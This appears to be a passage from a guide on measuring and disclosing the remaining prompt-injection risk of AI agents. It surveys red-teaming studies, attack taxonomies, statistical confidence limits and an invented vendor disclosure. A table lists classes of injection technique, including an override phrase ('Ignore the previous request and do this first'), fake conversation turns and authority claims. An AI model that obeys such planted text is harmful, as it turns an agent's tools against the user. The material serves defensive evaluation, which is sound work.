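Developers can reduce the bias to varying degrees by keeping some of the test separate from the training. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out all of agentic coding and one dataset from each of the other areas, such as web search. GPT-5.6's scores on these harder tests are more informative than its score on all of GPT-Red's attacks. But GPT-Red supplied many of the attacks used in both training and testing, so the scores are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle an attacker with a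 different style.

A stronger test uses a held-out attacker, one that played no part in the hardening. OpenAI now uses such attackers in its jailbreak tests, both with fixed prompts and in conversations where the attacker adapts over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models against the adaptive attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. For prompt injection, the closest equivalent in Astra's card is the Gray Swan benchmark. If a disclosure gives only one success rate, it should be the rate for a held-out attacker. If it also gives the rate for the training attacker, it should present that rate as a measure of how well the training worked.

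An attacker can also fail because its target is unfamiliar. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly against models they have not met before. A held-out attacker's low success rate could therefore mean either that the attacker is weak or that the agent is strong. To tell which, the assessor can run the same attacker on an older or undefended model and report both results. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the hardened agent is only weak evidence that the agent is strong.

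### *The Attacker Moves Second* and the work that followed

Researchers established the need for adaptive attackers before most of these models existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally been tested against fixed attacks, or automated ones not adapted to the defence, with reported attack success rates near zero.

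The team used four attack methods. The first used a model's internal gradients to improve the wording of an attack, the second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack, and the third generated new attacks from the best earlier ones. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the method that seemed most likely to work. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take.

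Attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences relied on prompting, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. They had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. PIGuard, the most effective filter, still let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

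These numbers are a poor guide to current agents. Most of the 12 were research defences, several added to small or open models, and none had the large-scale adversarial training that the leading developers have since adopted. The finding about human attackers also needs updating, because GPT-Red scored 84% against 13% for humans. But the two comparisons measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any participant solved it, whereas the GPT-Red paper describes its results as average success rates. A large crowd may still find an attack that an automated system misses, even if the typical member does much worse.

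Newer work suggests that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has shrunk for the best-defended models but stayed wide for others. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted Anthropic model, on 97 scenarios from AgentDojo. The benchmark's own fixed attack broke four of them, and the best adaptive attacker, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, broke six. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the fixed attack broke 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker broke 84.1%. The attacks on Haiku came from a fairly small model or from attackers trained elsewhere, so a stronger attacker might well do better. A deployer that runs an open-weight model should still assume that a good score against fixed attacks could fall sharply under adaptive ones.

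Attack success rates can depend heavily on the attacker, even when the scenarios stay the same. Wang and colleagues built an attacker, PIMiner, that keeps a library of strategies that worked before and refines each attack over about ten queries. On 21 scenarios from the 2025 contest, it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76.2%, GPT-5.1 in 61.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.9%. Human attackers in the contest succeeded in only 8.5% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the 13 models, but that figure is an average over thousands of attempts of mixed quality, while PIMiner's counts the scenarios it broke with about ten well-informed attempts at each.

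Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an email assistant failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with written rules against following instructions in emails. Willison took the result as a sign that the developers' training works, but still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Anthropic's own tests of the same model support his caution, because persistent attackers usually succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. The 6,000 failed attempts therefore belong in the row for email, not the one for computer use.

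### Why the variety of attacks matters

Suppose an assessor makes 10,000 attempts using versions of the same trick, such as a fake message from an administrator, and none succeeds. The deployer has learned a lot about that trick and almost nothing about others. The success rate would be the same if the attempts had covered thirty techniques and all failed, so the coverage table has to record separately how varied the attempts were.

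A contest in late 2025 gives an idea of how much variety a crowd can produce. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, for prizes worth $40,000. The participants found 8,648 attacks that worked. Every model was vulnerable to some of them, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a roughly constant rate until the contest closed, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

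The organisers also found strategies that worked on models from several companies and across 21 of the 41 harmful behaviors. An assessor who relied on one such strategy could report a high success rate with very little variety in the attacks. A developer could then train the agent against that strategy and report a large improvement, even though the agent remained vulnerable to other attacks.

Each of the contest's limits can be listed as a row in a coverage table. Each attack occupied one fixed place in one document, and the agent had a single turn in which to respond, so the contest did not test attacks that build up over a conversation or are spread over several documents. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. But the contest favoured the attackers in other ways, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and Dziemian and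 colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A few skilled participants found a large share of the attacks, so the attacks may be less varied in style than the total of 464 participants suggests.

Damianakis and Psounis designed their attacker, AutoPI, to find many different kinds of attack. It works from a published taxonomy of 34 techniques, divided into 132 more specific forms. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every form. If an injection fails, another model diagnoses the reason from what the agent did, and the first model rewrites the injection without changing its technique. The attacker needs no training and no access to the agent's internals.

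On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI's successful attacks used 31 of the 34 techniques. None of the three rival attackers succeeded with more than 22. However, one of them, Climbing the Hill, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI with the same amount of compute (84.1% against 42.9%). More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Climbing the Hill was therefore the better test of whether the agent could be broken, while AutoPI gave a fuller picture of how many ways there were to break it.

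The comparison favours AutoPI because it builds its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. They had every attacker's successes labelled from the text alone, regardless of what the attacker had intended, and they also compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival 20.4, so AutoPI still led, but by less than in the headline figures.

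Narrow attacks can also make hardening less effective. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user had pasted in. An assessor who tested only tool results would have recorded an improvement and missed this weakness.

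Even an adaptive attacker that can choose any technique may not find the agent's weakest point. In Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the same paper cites, the model resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and could use any technique. When the attacker had to use text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently spent many of its attempts on others.

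For the coverage table, this means splitting the hijacking row by technique as well as by route. AutoPI's taxonomy has six classes, which is a manageable number:

| How the planted text works | Example |
|---|---|
| Overrides the user's instructions | "Ignore the previous request and do this first" |
| Imitates a trusted format | A fake error message or a fake turn in the conversation |
| Disguises the text | Encoding, or a switch to another language |
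| Applies social pressure | A claim of authority or urgency |
| Changes the setting | A role-play or a piece of fiction |
| Dictates the form of the answer | An order to refuse first and then carry on |

An assessor can label each class of attack as tested, partly tested or untested, and list the number of attempts and successes beside it. Separate figures also reveal weaknesses that an average can hide. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. For the class in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, Wallace and colleagues report only that the success rate has fallen from 95% or more on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. The true figure may be far below 10%, but a deployer can't tell from the average.

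Six classes and three routes make 18 combinations, and adding languages and file types could bring the total to hundreds. An assessor with a limited budget should first try every class at least briefly on the routes that strangers can reach, then use the remaining attempts on the classes that came closest to succeeding. For the law firm, that means testing all six classes through incoming email before making a thousand more attempts with fake administrator messages.

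## Putting confidence limits on the measured risk

Each tested row of a coverage table needs a result with a confidence limit, because a test covers only a sample of the situations an agent will meet. A 2% attack success rate can justify different decisions depending on whether it was measured on 50 scenarios or 5,000.

### Two success rates from one test

Assessors count successes in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two rates can differ greatly for the same test.

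In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with thinking on and safeguards off. With 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, that is about 45 successes. They fell in 13 different scenarios, so a persistent attacker got through in 32.5% of the scenarios tested. A reader who saw only the 0.56% figure would conclude that the agent almost never fails.

Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one planted email to each of ten thousand firms gets a single attempt at each, so the attempt-level rate is closer to what the law firm faces. An opponent in a lawsuit who can email the firm's agent every day gets many attempts, and the scenario-level rate is the better guide. (Turning either rate into expected yearly losses also takes an estimate of how often attacks arrive.)

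A safeguard can appear to improve the attempt-level rate while worsening the scenario-level rate. When Anthropic added its injection probes to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the attempt-level rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a developer that published only the attempt-level rate would seem to have made progress.

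The two rates also diverged in the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

The report has to state both the number of attempts and how a scenario-level rate combines them. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on unstable jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if every repeated attempt works. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, but all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time. Both figures could appear as "attack success rate, ten attempts", and a larger sample would not make them comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival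 under an old one.

### What zero successes can rule out

When no attack succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose attackers can break a share *p* of all scenarios like those in the test, and the assessor draws *n* of them independently. Each scenario holds with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them hold with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

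(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With auto mode on, Opus 5 resisted all ten attempts in each of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of scenarios broken is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or 2.3%. This supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that these attackers would break at most 2.3% of comparable scenarios (about one in 44) within ten attempts. The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is that the true rate is higher. A two-sided 95% interval would run from 0 to 2.8%, so the report should say which kind it gives.

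The formula requires independent trials, and the ten attempts in one scenario are not independent. They share the same task, webpage and place to plant text, so an agent that resists the first attempt will probably resist the second. This means a developer can't justify applying the formula to all 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23% and make the result look ten times better.

The results without auto mode show how strong this dependence can be. Against Opus 5 with thinking on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48. If the successes had been independent, they would have broken roughly 40 scenarios, but they broke only 11.

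Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. For the 1,290 attempts here, the effective sample size ranges from 1,290 with no correlation to 129 with perfect correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 235, which makes the upper limit 1.3%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size.

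A large number of attempts can make a confidence interval look more precise than it is. For agents that used tools, Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because it is based on the number of attempts. But those attempts covered only 18 scenarios, one of which the researchers may have set aside with their trial round, and a small number of skilled people made many of the successful attempts. A new set of scenarios could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

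The rule of three also helps an assessor plan a test. To support a claim that attackers can break less than 1% of scenarios, the assessor needs 299 independent scenarios with no successful attacks, or 2,995 for a claim of less than 0.1%. One successful attack among the 299 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, so an assessor who expects a few successful attacks needs a larger test.

### Intervals for a handful of scenarios

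Realistic agent scenarios take a lot of work to build, so many tests have only a few dozen. Anthropic's computer-use test had 14. With thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in one of them, a scenario-level rate of 7.1%.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method works for samples this small. Its lower limit is the true rate at which one or more broken scenarios out of 14 would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which one or none would turn up that rarely. The interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%, so attackers might break anywhere from almost none of the computer-use scenarios to about a third of them.

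A confidence interval based on the number of attempts hides how much the risk varies between scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.9%. But all 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, so this narrow interval is a very poor guide to the success rate in a new scenario.

The textbook shortcut, which relies on the central limit theorem and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails here. For one scenario in 14 it gives −6% to 21%, and for zero in 129 it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut because evaluations rarely have the many independent samples it needs. The paper also found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, perform poorly, and it recommends more suitable frequentist methods or Bayesian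 intervals. Treating every rate as equally plausible at the start gives a Bayesian interval of 1.7% to 32% for the computer-use test, so the frequentist and Bayesian approaches lead to the same practical conclusion.

Intervals also discourage overconfident rankings. In the coding test, attackers broke 13 of 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 7 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 5. The exact intervals are 19% to 49% and 7% to 33%, which overlap considerably. Anthropic marks the best score in each column of its tables but notes that the marking ignores the margin of error. Both models faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario would be more sensitive than comparing the two intervals. Deployers can't do this because the card gives only totals. Developers could easily publish the results for each scenario without revealing any attacks.

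### From one attempt to many

Deployers often need to convert a rate for one number of attempts into a rate for another. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Published results show that this formula can overestimate the risk from repeated attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of cases. For fifteen attempts, the formula predicts 1 − 0.995^15, or 7.2%, but Anthropic measured 5.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even a rate of 0.45% would give 6.5%. Other tests show the same error, sometimes much larger.

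| Model and test | Average rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

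The formula overestimates because scenarios differ in difficulty, and extra attempts add nothing where the agent always resists or an earlier attempt has already succeeded. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine, the average would be 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.8. Fifteen attempts would break the weak scenario 54% of the time and the others never, so the scenario-level rate would be 5.4%, very close to the 5.5% that Anthropic measured. The real mix is surely less tidy, but most scenarios may still contribute little to the average.

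An estimate based on the average success rate can be too high overall and still understate the risk for a deployer whose own use resembles the weak scenario. In the computer-use test, the one broken scenario had 15 successes in 200 attempts, or 7.5%, about 14 times the average. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 69%, compared with 8% at the average rate. The report should therefore list the result for each scenario, or at least describe the worst one, so that the law firm can see whether its agent does anything similar.

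NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an older example, from early 2025, of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks. The formula predicts near-certain success within 25 attempts, but the measured rate rose only to 80%, because some tasks were much harder to get the agent to perform than others. The tasks also differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom, so their average doesn't measure any particular risk that a deployer could manage.

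An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may have a better chance on its hundredth attempt than on its first, so the success rate could rise faster than the formula predicts from early attempts. The assessor should measure the rate at the number of attempts the deployer cares about, and calculate it only when measurement would cost too much.

### Forecasting failures that the test was too small to show

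A deployed agent may face far more attacks than any assessor can run. Several recent methods extrapolate from a small test to a large number of attempts, and they improve on the simple formula by modelling how much scenarios differ.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied jailbreaks with repeated attempts. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. They estimate the parameters from the number of successes on each request. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that remain unbroken then shrinks in proportion to *N*^−*α*. Starting from a measured rate at *n* attempts, the forecast for *N* attempts is:

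rate at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

From 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, the new method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The comparison method, which applied 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* to each request separately, had an average error of 12.04 points. In one case, the true rate was 92.6%, the new method predicted 89.4% and the comparison method predicted 77.2%. The comparison method's prediction was too low because it estimates a zero chance of success for any request on which all 100 attempts failed, however many more attempts are made.

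The simple formula overestimates the rate when applied to an average over scenarios, but tends to underestimate it when applied to each scenario's own results. Anyone who discloses a calculated rate has to say which way they applied the formula.

The choice matters for agents too. Fitting a beta distribution to the two published Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.8 (0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% for fifteen) gives a rate of roughly 14% to 20% for 100 attempts, depending on how Anthropic rounded the figures. The simple formula gives 39%. Two rounded numbers are weak evidence for a forecast, so neither estimate belongs in a disclosure, but the gap between them shows why an assessor should collect results for each scenario.

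Feng and colleagues tested two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, on which every attack eventually succeeded for more than 70% of requests. The method has not yet been shown to work as well on hardened agents, where attacks rarely succeed. The method also assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, which rules out an attacker that learns from earlier attempts. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters describe one combination of requests, attacker, model and grader, and that the forecast may change if that combination does. Their confidence interval allows for uncertainty in *α* but treats the measured starting rate as exact, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.

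Rarer failures need a different method. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a query that seems to fail may still work once in a thousand tries. They estimate this chance for every query in a test set, keep the ten highest estimates, and fit a straight line relating a transformed version of the chance to the logarithm of how rare such a query is. They then extend the line to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to work.

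Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of misuse forecasts. The method underestimated the worst query's chance of eliciting harmful behavior 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast of one in 10,000 could still mean one in 1,000, so a disclosure should present such a forecast as an order of magnitude.

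Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. An agent that handles a stable stream of ordinary documents might meet these conditions, but one facing an attacker who studies its replies would not. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power. Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can move it considerably.

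*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the very small chance that a single query produces a harmful output, with far fewer samples than direct measurement needs. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful outputs. A deployer that reaches the model only through an API can't alter its internal activity, so the developer would have to do this work. The estimate also covers only queries that somebody has already written, and an attacker may think of others.

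### Errors that no interval covers

Everything so far deals with sampling error, the chance that another draw of similar scenarios would have given a different rate. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with validity, whether the test measures the right thing. If it doesn't, even a test of 10,000 scenarios can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

The scenarios may not resemble the deployer's work. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators state their statistical model. According to NIST's summary, the report separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the evaluator could have picked other questions. More attempts at the same 14 computer-use scenarios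 would measure the rate for those 14 more precisely, but only new scenarios can narrow the interval for computer use in general.

The report recommends a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On one set, the models answered each question fairly consistently but found some questions much harder than others. On the other, they were more erratic on each question. For an agent, the first pattern would mean that a deployer should look for the weak scenarios and keep the agent away from them. With the second, the agent might fail in almost any scenario if an attacker kept trying. Mixed models need extra assumptions, and even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so no statistical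 method can estimate a rate for court forms if none of the scenarios involved them.

Small grading errors can greatly distort the measured rate when successes are rare. If 40 of 8,000 attempts (0.5%) truly succeed and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the failures, it adds about 80 false successes and triples the measured rate. A grader that misses successes makes the measured rate too low, so the confidence limit must rise to account for them. If the grader catches only 80% of broken scenarios, the 2.3% limit for a clean browser test becomes 2.9%. Anthropic's browser test avoids much of this risk because a program checks whether the injected action took place, but many tests rely on a language model's judgement. Changing only the grader moved one of Feng and colleagues' results at 1,000 attempts from 98% to 88%.

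*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results, but this advice applies to both. It needs adjusting when successes are rare, because a random sample of 200 attempts at a 0.5% success rate would contain about one success. The assessor should have people review every flagged success and a random sample of the remaining attempts, and report both error rates.

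A stronger attacker can move the true rate far outside any interval. In NIST's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US and UK government institutes then wrote new attacks for that model and reached 81% on tasks they had held back. Even a perfectly calculated interval around the 11% would have described only the old attack. (A rate for the attacker used in hardening has the further bias that the agent has practised against it.)

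The measured risk also depends on how the assessor chose the attacks. Anthropic's Gray Swan set contains only attacks that worked on several of the models targeted in a contest. This makes the test harder than a random sample of attempts, most of which fail against every model. The test may still be easier than a real attack on Opus 5, because nobody wrote those attacks for that model.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against every model and found that the results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An assessor who used only attacks from weak models could therefore report a success rate near zero for a strong model, with a narrow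 confidence interval, while learning almost nothing about its weaknesses. Attacks often failed even when rerun against the model they had originally broken, so a single replay also understates what an attacker could do by trying again.

### When to withhold the number

A percentage can mislead even with an interval beside it, because people remember the percentage. The assessor should replace it with a qualitative statement if the interval is too wide to affect any decision, if nobody has checked the grader, or if the test used only fixed attacks that the developer already knew. The assessor should also do this for a forecast well beyond the range in which anyone has tested the method.

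Reporting the computer-use result as "7.1% of scenarios" suggests a precision that 14 scenarios can't provide. A more useful statement would be: "An automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario repeatedly broke one of 14 computer-use scenarios. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a rate for other tasks." The deployer learns that the weakness exists, that it was repeatable and that the test was small. If the developer also describes what the agent was doing in that scenario, the deployer learns what to avoid.

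There is still a strong case for publishing numbers, because words such as "low" or "robust" mean different things to different readers, and a developer can use them to avoid comparison. VentureBeat contrasted Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 with Google's model card for Gemini 3, which described the model as Google's most secure yet and reported improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. A security team could use Anthropic's figures to decide which kinds of agent to allow, but would mostly have to take Google's description on trust.

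Imperfect numbers can also reveal differences too large for their flaws to explain. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models in the Gray Swan contest differed sharply and that capability alone did not explain the differences, so comparative results can help users choose. Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading their absolute rates as measures of security in real use, since participants spread their effort unevenly. Even so, the seventeenfold difference between the strongest and weakest models is informative.

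The best compromise is to leave out the percentage but always report the counts. "One of 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each" is as honest as a qualitative statement, and a deployer with a statistician can calculate the confidence interval from it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance on analysing and reporting results, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use such reports. Many of them won't calculate an interval, so the qualitative statement should come first and the counts directly after it.

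The assessor also needs to set the rule for withholding percentages before the test begins. A developer that decides afterwards will be tempted to call the sample too small only when the result is bad. If the test plan includes a rule such as "no percentages from fewer than 30 scenarios", the assessor withholds the percentage from a 14-scenario test whether the result is clean or alarming.

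## Writing the disclosure so that a deployer can act on it

The person who decides whether an agent may pay invoices is rarely a statistician. They need to know whether to use the agent, for which work, and what to set up first.

The disclosure below is invented, including the agent, its developer and every figure. The agent reads emails from a company's suppliers and pays the invoices they send. The developer is writing to its customers, so "we" means the developer.

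> **Remaining risk in Payables Agent 3.2 (invented example)**
>
> **1. Decision summary.** You can use Payables Agent for invoices of up to €5,000 if you supply every control in part 6. It should not handle scanned invoices, which we have not tested. In 300 test scenarios, no fraudulent email caused a wrong payment, but up to about 1 in 100 such emails might still succeed. Some emails did get the agent to reveal other suppliers' prices.
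>
> **2. System assessed.** We tested version 3.2.1 from 2 to 13 November 2026, with reasoning on, our default instructions and email filter 5.0. The agent could read one mailbox, all supplier records and all purchase orders, send replies and submit payments. Its memory was empty at the start of each scenario, and nobody approved its payments. The full configuration record is attached.
>
> **3. Threats tested and untested.** We tested fake invoices and changed bank details, in emails and text-based PDFs, in English and German. We partly tested requests for other suppliers' data (100 scenarios, fixed attacks only) and mistakes without an attacker (80 ordinary tasks). We did not test scanned invoices, attacks spread over several emails, instructions planted in memory, or tampered accounting software. Current methods cannot test whether the agent behaves better because it recognises a test.
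>
> **4. Result with limits.** We used an automated attacker that was not used to train the agent. In each scenario it rehearsed up to 20 times on a copy of the agent, then sent one email. None of the 300 emails led to a wrong payment. At 95% confidence, at most about 1% of comparable emails would. If you receive 50 a year, that limit allows a 39% chance of at least one success and, with the payment cap in part 6, an expected loss of up to €2,500 a year.
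>
> **5. Known open weaknesses.** In 6 of 100 scenarios, an email got the agent to reveal another supplier's prices. In 2 of 80 ordinary tasks, the agent paid an invoice twice when the supplier resent it under a new number. We have fixed neither problem.
>
> **6. Controls you must supply.** Using the agent requires all of these controls:
>
> - Your bank or payment software limits each email to one payment of at most €5,000.
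> - Before anyone accepts new bank details, a person phones the supplier on a number you already hold.
> - The agent can open only the records of the supplier it is dealing with.
> - A person sends the agent's replies.
> - Second payments against the same purchase order are blocked.
> - The agent's memory is cleared after each email.
> - Scanned invoices go to a person.
> - Every payment request is logged outside the agent.
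>
> **7. Expiry.** This result expires on 13 May 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or filter. We will email your named contact at least two weeks before any planned change.
>
> **8. Incidents.** If you suspect a wrong payment or a leak, you should stop the agent, revoke its payment credentials, cancel queued payments and save the logs, then phone our incident line, which is open at all hours. If an incident at another customer could affect you, we will tell you within 24 hours.

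A finance director who stops reading after part 1 still learns the spending limit, the ban on scanned invoices and the worst known weakness. Later parts give the details for whoever sets up the agent.

Part 5 is needed because an agent can have a clean test result and still have known weaknesses. OpenAI found this with dots, its always-on agents. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 that GPT-Red had written to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded, nor did any of 2,638 further attempts in which the attacker kept refining one email. Human red-teamers still found weaknesses, though their attacks typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several applications. OpenAI tightened its confirmation policies and launched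 dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. A customer who saw only the 16,600 failed emails would not have known that permissive instructions made attacks easier.

### What the clean result allows

With no successes in 300 independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.99%, by the zero-success formula. The rest of part 4 follows from that limit:

chance of at least one success in 50 attacks = 1 − (1 − 0.0099)^50 ≈ 39%

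expected successes in a year = 50 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.5

expected loss in a year = 0.5 × €5,000 ≈ €2,500

These figures are the worst that remain plausible after the test, so the developer should not present them as forecasts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success would be about 5% and the expected loss would be €250. The company could also lose more than €2,500, because at the limit there is a 9% chance of two or more successes in a year, which could cost €10,000 or more.

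The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the tested ones. A company that receives most of its invoices as scans can't use it, because the test contained no scans. The figure of 50 attacks is even less certain, and only the deployer can supply it. Last year's count of fraudulent invoices is a reasonable start, but it omits undetected ones, and attackers may send more once they know software reads the mailbox. With 500 attacks a year, the expected loss at the limit would be €25,000 and at least one success would be almost certain.

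The formula treats each email as an independent attempt, but an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again, so the company could suffer several losses before anyone notices the first. The loss figure also holds only if the cap applies to each email and works whatever the model does. If one email could trigger ten payments of €5,000, the limit on the expected loss would be ten times higher. The figure covers only the money paid, not other harms such as leaked prices or the time staff spend investigating.

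The cap is the easiest part of the calculation to change. Lowering it to €2,500 halves the possible loss immediately, but a person then has to pay more of the invoices. Getting the same improvement from testing would take about 600 clean scenarios instead of 300.

### Giving each risk an owner and a control

The controls in part 6 are meant to work even if an attacker has taken over the agent, a case the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends designing for. In the NCSC blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. At worst, an injection then lets an attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C therefore puts more weight on ordinary software safeguards that limit what the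 agent can do than on keeping malicious text away from it.

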